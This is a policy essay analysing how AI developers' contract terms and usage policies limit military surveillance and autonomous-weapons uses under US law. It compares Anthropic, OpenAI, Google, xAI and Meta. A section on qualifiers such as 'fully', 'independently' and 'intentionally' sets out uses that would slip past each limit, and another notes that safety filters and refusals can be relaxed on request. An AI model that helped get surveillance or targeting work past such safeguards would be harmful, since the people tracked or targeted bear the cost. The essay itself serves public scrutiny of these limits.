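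It is hard to distinguish a company that has principles from one that wants to be known for them. Customers and recruits will believe in a company's limits only if it keeps them even when it loses revenue by doing so, so both kinds of company would refuse to drop their limits in a public dispute. They would differ over limits the public never hears about. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in private talks and kept two that are easy to explain to voters. That fits a concern for reputation, but also Amodei's view that the uses those two restrictions cover were the most dangerous.

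None of its main rivals has publicly faced such a clear choice. OpenAI's quick deal for classified work is consistent with seeking revenue, but also with believing that soldiers shouldn't go without a good model. Google gave up its Maven income in 2018, but it did so to satisfy its employees.

The committed sums are too small to support the simplest charge, that the Pentagon bought the changes with its 2025 contracts. Companies could still have had a commercial motive if they expected defense work to grow or wanted goodwill in Washington. For OpenAI, Google and Meta, commercial ambition and a sincere belief in democratic leadership would have led to the same decisions through 2025, so those decisions don't show which mattered more. Anthropic's refusal is fairly good evidence that immediate revenue alone did not determine its choices, but it doesn't show whether the company acted on principle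 or out of concern for its reputation. To learn why Google dropped its list, an outsider would need to know what its managers expected to sell, and to whom, before February 2025.

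## What "any lawful use" and human-rights standards permit

In February 2025, Google changed what it could sell by replacing a list of prohibited uses that included weapons with a promise about international law and human rights. A supplier that accepts the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause gives up even that limit. How much the old list, the new promise and the Pentagon clause differ in practice depends on what the law says and who decides when it is unclear.

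### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. Drivers know in advance what it forbids, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to enforce it. A law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Drivers can guess what it forbids, but they find out for certain only when a judge considers the road, weather and traffic at the time.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) argues that rules and standards differ mainly in that lawmakers decide what a rule means before anyone acts, while courts decide what a standard means afterward. Writing a rule takes more work because lawmakers have to study the possible cases in advance. Standards take more work to use, since people have to predict how a court will decide, and the court has to work out the answer when a case arrives.

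Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule on military AI takes 100 hours of expert time to write and one hour to apply to each new use, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and four to apply. After *n* uses, the rule has taken 100 + *n* hours and the standard 10 + 4*n*. The totals are equal at 30 uses, and after that the rule takes less time. If one rule fits all the uses, this favors rules, because a department with three million people would pass 30 uses almost immediately. But if a ship's defenses, a night raid and a cyber operation each need separate study, each requires another 100 hours of rule-writing.

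Rules can also prohibit too much or too little. A ban on "weapons" could stop a company from helping to intercept a missile, while allowing software that compiles lists of people to bomb. A standard can fit each case better, but only if whoever applies it has good information and wants to get the answer right. A judge usually knows little about the model or the operation until someone brings a lawsuit.

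The courts in Kaplow's analysis are separate from the people they judge. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful, and often nobody else reviews their decision. Because they are judging their own institution's conduct, they will probably tend to approve it.

### Google's two texts and the Pentagon's clause

| | Google's 2018 list | Google's 2025 wording | "Any lawful use" |
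|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Is the use on the list? | Do the benefits outweigh the risks, within international law and human rights? | Is the use legal? |
| Who decides | Google | Google | Government lawyers, sometimes a court |
| When | Before Google takes the work | Project by project | Whenever the military uses the model |
| Can the supplier refuse a legal use? | Yes | Yes | No |

Google's 2018 list was less rule-like than it looked. The weapons item named a type of product, but someone still had to decide what a product's "principal purpose" was. The surveillance item covered only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", which is a standard, so Google replaced one surveillance standard with another in 2025.

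A human-rights standard differs from a legality standard because a government can legalize an abuse. If a parliament let the police read everyone's mail, doing so would be lawful in that country but would still violate the right to privacy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy. Because it bans arbitrary interference as well as unlawful interference, a lawful interference can still violate it.

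The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has little direct force in American courts, because the Senate ratified it on the understanding that people could not sue under it without further legislation. American governments have also long held that it doesn't bind them outside US territory. A Pentagon lawyer judging whether a surveillance operation is lawful will therefore look mostly to the Constitution, American statutes and executive orders. A company applying a human-rights standard in good faith would also have to ask whether the surveillance was necessary and proportionate.

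"Any lawful use" and human-rights standards differ much less on weapons than on surveillance. The main international rules on killing in war are the laws of war, which allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters and also bind American forces. A company can promise to respect international law and still sell missiles, so Google's 2025 wording limits surveillance more than it limits weapons. Google also promised to follow only "widely accepted" principles, which gives it some room to disregard a principle that a major government disputes.

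### What American law allows on surveillance

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search someone's private papers. For decades, courts generally didn't extend this protection to information people had given to a bank or phone company.

The Supreme Court narrowed that exception in 2018, when it held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the court applied similar reasoning to shorter periods. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had obtained location data from Google through a "geofence" warrant, which covers the phones in a given area at a given time. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is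 a Search* (2026) explains that the court held that access to a few hours of data counts as a search. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority left it to lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

#### Data that the government buys

In both cases the police had demanded data from a company. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that government agencies say they need no warrant when they buy such data instead. Bang and Gallagher write in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that the Defense Department buys from data brokers, who repackage information from sources such as advertising marketplaces.

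*Chatrie* can support either side of this dispute. In the passages that Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes, the court said that a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy in "records about his cell phone's location", and that police intruded on it when they "demand[ed] the information". The decision doesn't settle whether the intrusion depends on the demand. A purchase may fall outside the ruling if it does, but if the privacy of the records is enough, buying them is as intrusive as demanding them.

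The US military appears to buy large amounts of commercial data. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to a 2020 Motherboard report that Just Security cites. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon has acknowledged buying commercial data but has not revealed how much.

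A 2024 policy framework asks intelligence agencies to take extra care with "sensitive" commercial data. Data counts as sensitive if it includes a "substantial" volume of identifying information about Americans, or more than a minimal volume showing their patterns of life over an extended period. The agency that buys a dataset also decides whether it meets these tests and which protections to apply.

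#### Foreign intelligence that includes Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies such as the CIA and the NSA collect communications overseas without a warrant. They can also pick up the messages of Americans in contact with foreign targets, as WTOP's *Trump signs bill extending controversial surveillance powers until April 30* (2026) explains. If a student in Ohio emails a cousin abroad whom the NSA is watching, the agency gets the student's side of the conversation too. Critics want officials to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. Congress twice extended the program briefly in April 2026, and the three-year renewal that the House passed that month had no warrant requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026).

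Other foreign intelligence work takes place mainly under Executive Order 12333, which presidents can amend without Congress. The best-known guide to how these rules might apply to AI contracts is *All Lawful Use*, a March 2026 guest post by anonymous readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. They are not lawyers, but they consulted an expert in national security law. They write that an agency may not seek data on Americans in bulk, but may keep what it obtains incidentally and search it only for particular people.

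They also say that officials have called building a database "gathering" and searching it "collecting." With these definitions, an intelligence chief could deny under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans.

A limit on searches works best when an analyst has to name a person first. Just Security points out that an analyst using a language model can instead start from a characteristic and ask which people in a dataset are likely to attend a protest. The model can infer an answer from messages that never mention a protest. It is hard to predict whether agency rules would treat that question as a targeted search, because many of the rules were written for searches by name or phone number.

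During the Vietnam War, the US Army had about 1,500 agents watch civil rights groups and antiwar protesters, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. That is about 67 files per agent, which an AI model could draft in minutes.

American law still forbids a good deal. An agency that wants to wiretap an American suspected of spying needs approval from a special court. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include law enforcement. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told The Hill that, given the restrictions in US law, it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model for mass surveillance. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue in a brief filed by the ACLU (2026) that existing law is inadequate for AI tools applied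 to the government's immense datasets. Both can be right, since the law may permit surveillance that officials don't plan to carry out.

### A city's phones, with names attached

Suppose an intelligence office in the Pentagon buys a month of location records for a million phones in an American city. The records identify each phone by an advertising code instead of a name. A model finds where each phone is at night and during working hours, searches for someone who lives at the first address and works at the second, and checks the match against social media. If 98% of the matches are right, 20,000 phones are linked to the wrong person's name.

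Under its 2018 list, Google would have had to decide whether this broke an internationally accepted norm. It could have allowed the use because the government was only buying what advertisers buy, or refused because privacy norms exist to prevent a state from tracking a whole city without suspicion. A customer could not have overruled a refusal.

The 2025 wording gives Google a somewhat clearer reason to refuse. Tracing one suspected bomb maker's contacts might be a proportionate invasion of privacy, but naming every phone owner in the city could hardly be. Google would still have to learn what the customer was doing, and it could still judge the benefits generously.

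Under "any lawful use", the office needs no warrant to buy the records, on the agencies' reading of *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, but it does need an authorized purpose. If it wanted only a list of people who had attended a protest, the purchase would conflict with the Privacy Act and probably the First Amendment. If it wanted to find Americans in contact with a foreign terrorist group, it could claim a legitimate foreign intelligence purpose, and it might build the same database of a million people to find them.

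The definition of such a group can also change. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe as terrorist groups, which could allow investigations of American organizations with even a distant connection to them. Once the database exists, the main legal limits are on how officials search it and use the results. A supplier that has accepted the clause can't refuse the work on the grounds that the database covers everyone. It would have to show that the use was illegal.

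An explicit ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" would work better here, but only if the parties agreed that buying the records counts as surveillance. Michael has said that existing law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance. The Pentagon doesn't count such purchases as surveillance, so it could buy the records without contradicting him. A Lawfare article supporting Anthropic's lawsuit still says the company's red lines "need some refinement".

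### What American law requires of weapons

The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as they do to rifles. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. These duties belong to people, so a commander can't pass them to a drone. They are also general standards, with no rule on how long before an attack a person must make the decision.

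Astral Codex Ten found no act of Congress that specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The most specific American text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when such a weapon uses force, but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*.

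The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though many people assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the previous version, notes that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The 2023 version didn't change that. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may have exercised enough judgment before launch to satisfy the directive.

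#### The review and its exceptions

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before forces use it in operations. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended. They also check that engineers have tested it under realistic conditions and that lawyers have reviewed it for consistency with domestic and international law.

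Several kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships, vehicles or drones by firing at objects such as incoming missiles
- systems that use nonlethal means, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones.

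Outsiders can't tell whether the review has stopped any weapon, or whether the exceptions cover most of what the military wants to build. The 2023 version clarified the process but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. That September, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system".

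#### The 2026 revision

On June 5, 2026, Trump told Hegseth in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* to update the directive within 90 days, by around September 3, and to review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest one outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline, or it may have finished a new version without publishing it.

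There are signs that a revision could loosen existing restraints. In his January memorandum, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to make all existing AI policy guidance consistent with the memorandum. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which the 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to follow, are an obvious candidate for reassessment. But Trump's memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable AI systems, so a revision could remove some approvals and keep the testing.

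### A drone that picks its own tanks

A drone might fly to an area ten kilometers square, search it for an hour, and fire without human approval at any tank it finds. Google's 2018 list ruled out building such a drone, since its principal purpose is to destroy things and injure people. The list might still have allowed Google to sell the army a general model that planned the drone's route.

Under the 2025 wording, Google could probably build the drone. Countries have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty or even a definition, according to Just Security, so it would be hard to claim that a widely accepted principle forbids them all. If tests showed that the drone could tell tanks from ambulances, Google would only have to weigh the benefits against the risks.

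Under an "any lawful use" contract, whether the drone may be used depends on the attack. It could comply with the laws of war fairly easily against an enemy division advancing through empty desert. But in a town where farm machinery and armored vehicles share the roads, a commander who launched the drone knowing that it sometimes confused the two might be acting illegally. By signing the contract long before, the supplier would have allowed both attacks to the extent that the law did.

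Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class such as "tanks". The drone in this example is therefore autonomous and needs the senior review. If an operator sends it after five tanks that a scout has just seen, it may count as semi-autonomous and not need that review.

Just Security raises a harder version of this case. A drone swarm sets out to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time it arrives. If the drones search for each tank separately, they could hit tanks outside the group the operator chose. The directive doesn't settle whether this is allowed.

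A missing approval might also not breach the contract. The directive is department policy, and a weapon can comply with the Constitution, every statute and the laws of war without the signatures the directive requires. If "lawful" covers only those higher sources of law, the supplier can't object that the Pentagon skipped its own review. Even if "lawful" includes department policy, the directive gives the supplier little lasting protection, because the Pentagon can change it.

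| | Naming a city's phones | A drone that picks its own tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 list | Ruled out only if it breaks an accepted norm | Ruled out |
| Google's 2025 wording | Hard to justify for a whole city | Probably allowed |
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed for an authorized purpose, on the agencies' reading | Allowed if the attack obeys the laws of war |

Google's change of wording mattered much more for the drone than for the phones. Accepting the Pentagon's clause matters more for the phones, because it removes Google's main ground for refusing to name them but adds little permission to build the drone.

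### Which law counts, and who interprets it

A contract that allows "any lawful use" usually refers to the law on the day of use, rather than on the day of signing. OpenAI officials have said they meant their own agreement to refer to the law on the day of signing, but the expert Astral Codex Ten consulted considered that interpretation highly unusual and doubted it would hold if the law changed.

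Suppose a company signed a contract in January 2026. In June, *Chatrie* made it harder for the government to demand location data, so under the usual reading the contract then permitted slightly less. If the Pentagon later removed the senior review of autonomous weapons, the contract might permit more. Fixing the law at the date of signing would block only the second change, because a contract can't authorize something that has since become illegal. A fixed date can therefore only make a contract stricter than current law. A cautious supplier has good reason to want one, and the Pentagon has good reason to refuse, especially now that the directive comes up for review every year.

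Interpreting the law is a harder problem, because in a classified program the agency's lawyers usually decide what is legal, sometimes with advice from the Justice Department. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that President George W. Bush could authorize the mass collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Other Justice Department officials disagreed so strongly that many threatened to resign.

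The government later changed its legal basis for collecting phone records to a section of the Patriot Act, and a secret court approved the collection from 2006 onward. The public learned of this in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In 2015, soon after it first had the chance to review the program, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized it. By then, the government had treated the program as lawful for about nine years. An AI supplier bound by "any lawful use" in those years would have had no basis for refusing to analyze the records, even if it had known what they were.

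Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University, said that whatever a company puts in its AI contract, the Pentagon will use the technology "for what it perceives to be lawful" (quoted in cybertechmag, 2026).

Trump's June memorandum doesn't give outsiders much more to rely on. It bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but an agency's own superiors can authorize surveillance, and unlawful surveillance was already forbidden. The White House states that the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and it ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules may be secret. In Kaplow's account, courts decide what a standard requires after people act. If a program is secret and nobody can challenge it, that decision may come years late or not at all.

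Secrecy also makes named prohibitions hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have known whether an analyst was breaking its ban. But a named prohibition gives the analyst, or an inspector who later reads the file, a definite standard for judging the work. If a contract bans matching purchased location data to Americans' names, an inspector needs only to see that someone did it. If the contract bans unlawful surveillance, the inspector also has to reject the agency's legal opinion.

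### The defense of legality standards

One advantage of legality standards is flexibility. The laws of war apply even to weapons that nobody had imagined when governments wrote them, while a list of forbidden products goes out of date. Legality standards can also permit autonomous weapons that are useful and hard to object to. Astral Codex Ten, which is critical of "any lawful use", accepts that full autonomy is appropriate today for some missile defenses on Navy ships. A contract that banned all autonomous weapons would be open to Michael's complaint that nobody can write every exception in advance.

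The law can also become stricter for everyone at once. No company had to renegotiate its contract to benefit from the *Chatrie* ruling, whereas a company's own prohibition covers only its own model. Breaking the law can also have worse consequences than breaching a supplier's terms, because an official who conducts illegal surveillance may face prosecution, while a breach of terms probably leads to a contract dispute.

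Putting the same clause in every contract also treats vendors equally, because none can win business by offering looser rules than its rivals. This removes one of the pressures that critics blame for eroding limits, but it does so by setting every company's limit at the legal minimum.

The best argument for that minimum is that the public wrote it. This is partly true of surveillance, where Congress has passed detailed statutes and the Supreme Court added a new protection as recently as June. But Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that Congress has yet to set clear limits on AI and that the government faces few limits on commercial data. The argument is much less true of autonomous weapons. The laws of war are public law, but the only detailed American rules come from the Pentagon, which can waive them for its own weapons and is now rewriting them.

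## Which limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance remain

The Pentagon can rewrite its own rules on autonomous weapons, and it interprets the law as allowing it to buy data on Americans without a warrant. Any stricter limits have to come from AI developers' terms of sale. By late 2026, few such terms remained, and most of their texts were secret. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contract, and a court has described Anthropic's terms. Most of what the public knows about Google's terms comes from one anonymous source.

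### What each developer forbids

Anthropic's public policy is the most detailed. The version that the website ConductAtlas lists as taking effect on November 12 bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the mounting of weapons on drones. It also bans tracking people without their consent, even "through analysis of previously collected data", which would cover location records that an agency had bought.

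A government contract can set aside Anthropic's bans on particular uses of its AI. The Pentagon's terms kept two, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California described as covering "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic has not dropped either, but they now restrict very little because the Pentagon has moved nearly all its classified work to other suppliers.

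In April 2026, Google signed an agreement for classified work that allows "any lawful government purpose". Google has confirmed the agreement but not its details, which a source gave to The Information. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that Google's AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight ...". It's unclear whether human oversight would make mass surveillance acceptable too. The Next Web applies the oversight condition only to weapons, while Android Authority's wording also covers surveillance.

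The ambiguity may not matter, because Android Authority describes both limits as recommendations that the government can ignore. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* adds that Google has no veto and must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026) reported during the talks that one proposal would bar Gemini's use in autonomous weapons that lack "a human in the loop". If both accounts are accurate, a fairly clear requirement became one that depends on what "appropriate" means.

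Google still turns down some weapons work, although its contract doesn't seem to require this and no public rule does. In February, it quietly dropped out of the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. That leaves it no ground for refusing a legal use of either kind. In its public policy, the company, which now calls itself SpaceXSI there, aims to "maximize your control over how you use our Service" within the bounds of law and safety (SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026)). Built In describes the language of the Pentagon's deals with Microsoft and Amazon as similar, but the contracts themselves are not public.

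Meta still bars most Llama users from military work and espionage, but it has exempted the security agencies of the United States and four allies. Even where the ban applies, it is weakly enforced. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that many developers train their models to refuse requests that would break their policies. But the risks Meta listed for this training in Llama 2 were crime, hateful content and unqualified advice, not military work. Meta also can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

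| | Wording for military customers | Whom the surveillance limit protects | Main exceptions | Enforcement | Who interprets it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare" | Americans | Foreign intelligence, partly autonomous weapons | Contract only | The Pentagon |
| OpenAI | No "intentional" domestic surveillance; no "independently" directing autonomous weapons where rules require human control | US persons and nationals | Unintended collection; weapons that no rule puts under human control | Contract, filters, model refusals, cleared staff | The Pentagon, though OpenAI runs the filters |
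| Google (reported) | Neither use "without appropriate human oversight and control" | People in the US, presumably | The government can ignore the advice | Filters that Google must adjust on request | The government |
| xAI | "All lawful use" | Nobody beyond what the law protects | None needed | No known limit to enforce | The government |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Reportedly similar to the other lawful-use deals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
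| Meta | No military use or espionage | Everyone, in principle | US and allied security agencies and their contractors | License only | The user |

### The OpenAI agreement

OpenAI's weapons limit changed between the announcement and the contract. On February 27, Altman wrote that the deal reflected the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", as The Intercept (2026) reported. The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gave the limit as a red line against using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". But in the contract language in the same post, the Pentagon promises only that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

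OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where another rule requires human control, which removes most of the limit. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Where a rule does require human control, the Pentagon already had to comply, so the clause only makes breaking that rule a breach of contract as well. The third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores, has the same weakness, because the contract covers only decisions that already need a person's approval.

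OpenAI says the agreement locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, so that later changes can't loosen it. The published wording supports this best for the testing requirement, which cites the directive by date (January 25, 2023). The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so if the Pentagon relaxed that policy, the limit on directing weapons might loosen while the testing requirement stayed in place.

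#### The surveillance amendment

The original surveillance clause was about as weak. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but an agency that follows almost any procedure can call its monitoring constrained. Critics told Axios that the agreement could allow surveillance of US citizens.

On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. US persons are, roughly, citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in the US might not be covered.

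The wording on purchased data is stricter than the agencies' reading of the law. An Army office that wanted to follow a union organizer might find a lawful purpose for buying location records from a data broker, but it would break its contract if it used OpenAI's model for the tracking. Anthropic had failed to get a similar restriction a few days earlier, when Michael still wanted to keep access to commercial data.

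It is unclear why the Pentagon conceded. It may have wanted to quiet criticism of its new supplier, or thought the wording still left it enough discretion. The amendment opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could take to mean that any lawful surveillance is allowed. That reading is strained, because the next sentence specifically names purchased data, but the Pentagon's lawyers would be the first to interpret the wording. Anthropic had a similar worry about the terms it was offered in February. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that Anthropic thought those terms did too little to stop the department from setting the restrictions aside.

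OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services under this agreement. This limit is clear but easy to change, since Altman said that supplying those agencies would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

OpenAI was also among the companies that signed agreements for classified networks on May 1, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). It is not clear whether the March wording carried over to the new agreement.

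#### Filters, staff and refusals

Besides the contract, OpenAI says it relies on running the model only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and on having engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, but a weapon with a radio link could use a model in the cloud. The cloud workaround that Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed had the same gap.

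OpenAI also says it will not supply models with their "guardrails off". The phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed document that The Intercept obtained suggests that the Pentagon wanted something close to that. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, and a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with the company. Google has reportedly agreed to change its filters on request, so technical safeguards are as negotiable as contract terms.

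### Uses that get past the qualifiers

Each of the following uses would plausibly satisfy the limit that contains the word in question, assuming that the use is otherwise legal.

- "Fully": Amodei uses the term only for weapons with no human in the loop. Suppose a drone picks a target and fires unless a soldier, who is watching 30 drones at once, cancels the attack within five seconds. The soldier is still in the loop, if only just.
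- "Independently": A model ranks targets and an officer approves them in batches of 100. The model has not directed a weapon by itself. ChatGPT already runs in the Maven system, where forces select targets, though Michael, who mentioned this to Vincent, did not say what it does there.
- "Appropriate": A commander sets an area and a time and lets 50 drones choose what to hit there, which Pentagon lawyers could call appropriate oversight.
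- "Domestic": A military office buys a month of location records for every phone in Toronto, and a model works out whose they are. The limits at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't protect Canadians.
- "Mass": An agency compiles files on 3,000 protest organizers, one at a time, and notes a separate suspicion in each. No developer has said how many people make surveillance "mass". OpenAI's amendment leaves the word out, so on paper it protects even a single organizer.
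- "Intentionally": A military command copies all the traffic on a foreign phone network and has a model sort it. The traffic includes thousands of calls from Americans to relatives abroad, but nobody set out to monitor them.

Most of these words serve a purpose. A ban on all autonomous weapons would cover the guns that defend ships against missiles, and without "intentionally", one stray message from an American could put the Pentagon in breach. But each word also leaves the customer to make a judgment that the developer could have made in advance.

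Anthropic sets specific limits for civilian machines. If a customer lets Claude steer a delivery drone among people without approving each move, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and "stop it at any time", and the drone must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection. Anthropic's Pentagon limits are much less specific. An army couldn't accept the rule about lost connections for a drone that has to operate under jamming, but it could agree to give a person a minimum time to cancel a strike.

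### The erosion test

Critics of the loosening predicted that each exception would make the next one easier. Comparing what the developers prohibited in 2023 with what they prohibit now is one way to test that prediction. The comparison excludes xAI because it was founded only in 2023, and Microsoft and Amazon because their Pentagon terms are secret.

| | Removed | Narrowed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
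| Anthropic | None of its main bans | Weapons and surveillance bans, for chosen governments; the ban on police uses | Public bans on weapons, tracking and battlefield management | Explicit bans on targeting software, arming drones and tracking with old data |
| OpenAI | Ban on "military and warfare" | Weapons ban, through case-by-case exceptions | Public ban on weapons work | Surveillance limit in its Pentagon contract |
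| Google | Named bans on weapons and on surveillance that breaks accepted norms | None | General tests of harm and international law | Advice against two uses, reportedly |
| Meta | None | Military ban, for five governments | The same ban for everyone else | None known |

Anthropic's public bans on weapons and tracking are more explicit than they were in 2023, while its ban on police work is narrower. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already banned weapons, battlefield management and tracking people without consent. It also banned nearly all law enforcement uses, apart from office work and tasks such as finding missing persons, and it had no clause allowing different terms for governments.

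The larger change was for governments. The first exceptions, in June 2024, allowed uses such as warning of possible military activity, but kept the bans on domestic surveillance and on designing or using weapons. By February 2026, Anthropic was defending limits only on *mass* domestic surveillance and *fully* autonomous weapons. These limits are much narrower than the bans it had kept less than two years earlier, though Amodei is right that Anthropic never allowed the Pentagon either of those two uses.

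Anthropic's rules for the public and for the military differ most on cyber operations. In an update that took effect in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) tightened its public usage policy by adding a section on attacks against computers and networks, because its models had become much better at acting on their own. The same new ability led it, at some point, to loosen its rules for the military, and by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations.

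The critics are right that limits on military customers have loosened. All four developers now allow at least some governments more uses than they did in 2023. OpenAI and Google each removed a broad written ban and have not restored it.

Not every change has loosened the limits. OpenAI tightened its surveillance wording within three days of announcing the deal, while critics were attacking it. This suggests that outside pressure can strengthen a limit, at least while a deal is new and in the news. Pressure from employees seems to have become less effective. In 2018, Google gave up Project Maven after a staff revolt. In 2026, nearly 600 employees opposed the classified agreement in an open letter, but management signed the agreement anyway, according to Fortune (2026).

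The comparison can't show why the limits changed, but Google's change is the hardest to attribute to learning from experience, because the company never said what had shown that its bans on specific uses were wrong.

### What a stable limit needs

For a limit to last, its wording must be clear enough that the developer and the customer would usually agree on whether a use breaks it. Someone outside the unit doing the work must be able to find out about a breach, and the breach must have consequences for the customer. The developer must also keep the limit when the customer pushes back.

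Detecting forbidden uses is harder than OpenAI's description of its safeguards suggests. Its filters include classifiers, programs that look for signs of a forbidden use. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that military users send a million prompts a day and ten of them are part of illegitimate surveillance. A classifier that catches 90% of the bad prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 10,009, of which only nine would be part of illegitimate surveillance. OpenAI's cleared staff would have to review more than 1,100 flagged prompts for each of those nine. The same problem will arise whenever forbidden uses are rare.

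A prompt may also not show whether a use is allowed. A request to match 500 phones to their owners' names looks much the same whether the phones are in Ohio or Yemen, and whether the owners are suspected terrorists or journalists. A reviewer needs to know where the data came from and why the analyst wants the match. OpenAI said in February that its setup would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but by July it had accepted that it might see little of the most sensitive work.

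The Pentagon would lose little by breaching any one developer's limits. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract over a breach, but doesn't expect to need to. Termination would have been a serious threat when the Pentagon depended on a single model, but it now has several. Having several suppliers protects soldiers if one suddenly withdraws, but it also reduces the consequences of breaking a supplier's rules.

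| | Clear wording | Detection | Cost of a breach | Survival under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, both limits | Partial | Poor | Low | Good |
| OpenAI, surveillance | Fairly good | Partial | Low | Untested |
| OpenAI, autonomous weapons | Poor | Partial | Low | Untested |
| Google, both limits (reported) | Poor | Unknown | None | Poor |
| Meta, general military ban | Good | Poor | Low | Poor |

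Anthropic has kept its limits under the most pressure. It kept them when it lost its federal customers, and again when a federal appeals court in September upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company, as Federal Times reported. But Anthropic could never see whether the Pentagon was obeying the limits, and they now apply to almost none of the department's work. Google's reported limits are the weakest in the table, since the government can ignore them without breaking the contract. Meta's ban is clear, but the company made exceptions for the customers most likely to want them.

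OpenAI's weapons clause would probably remain, mostly because the Pentagon has little reason to oppose it. The clause loosens whenever the Pentagon loosens its own policy, so it hardly restricts the Pentagon.

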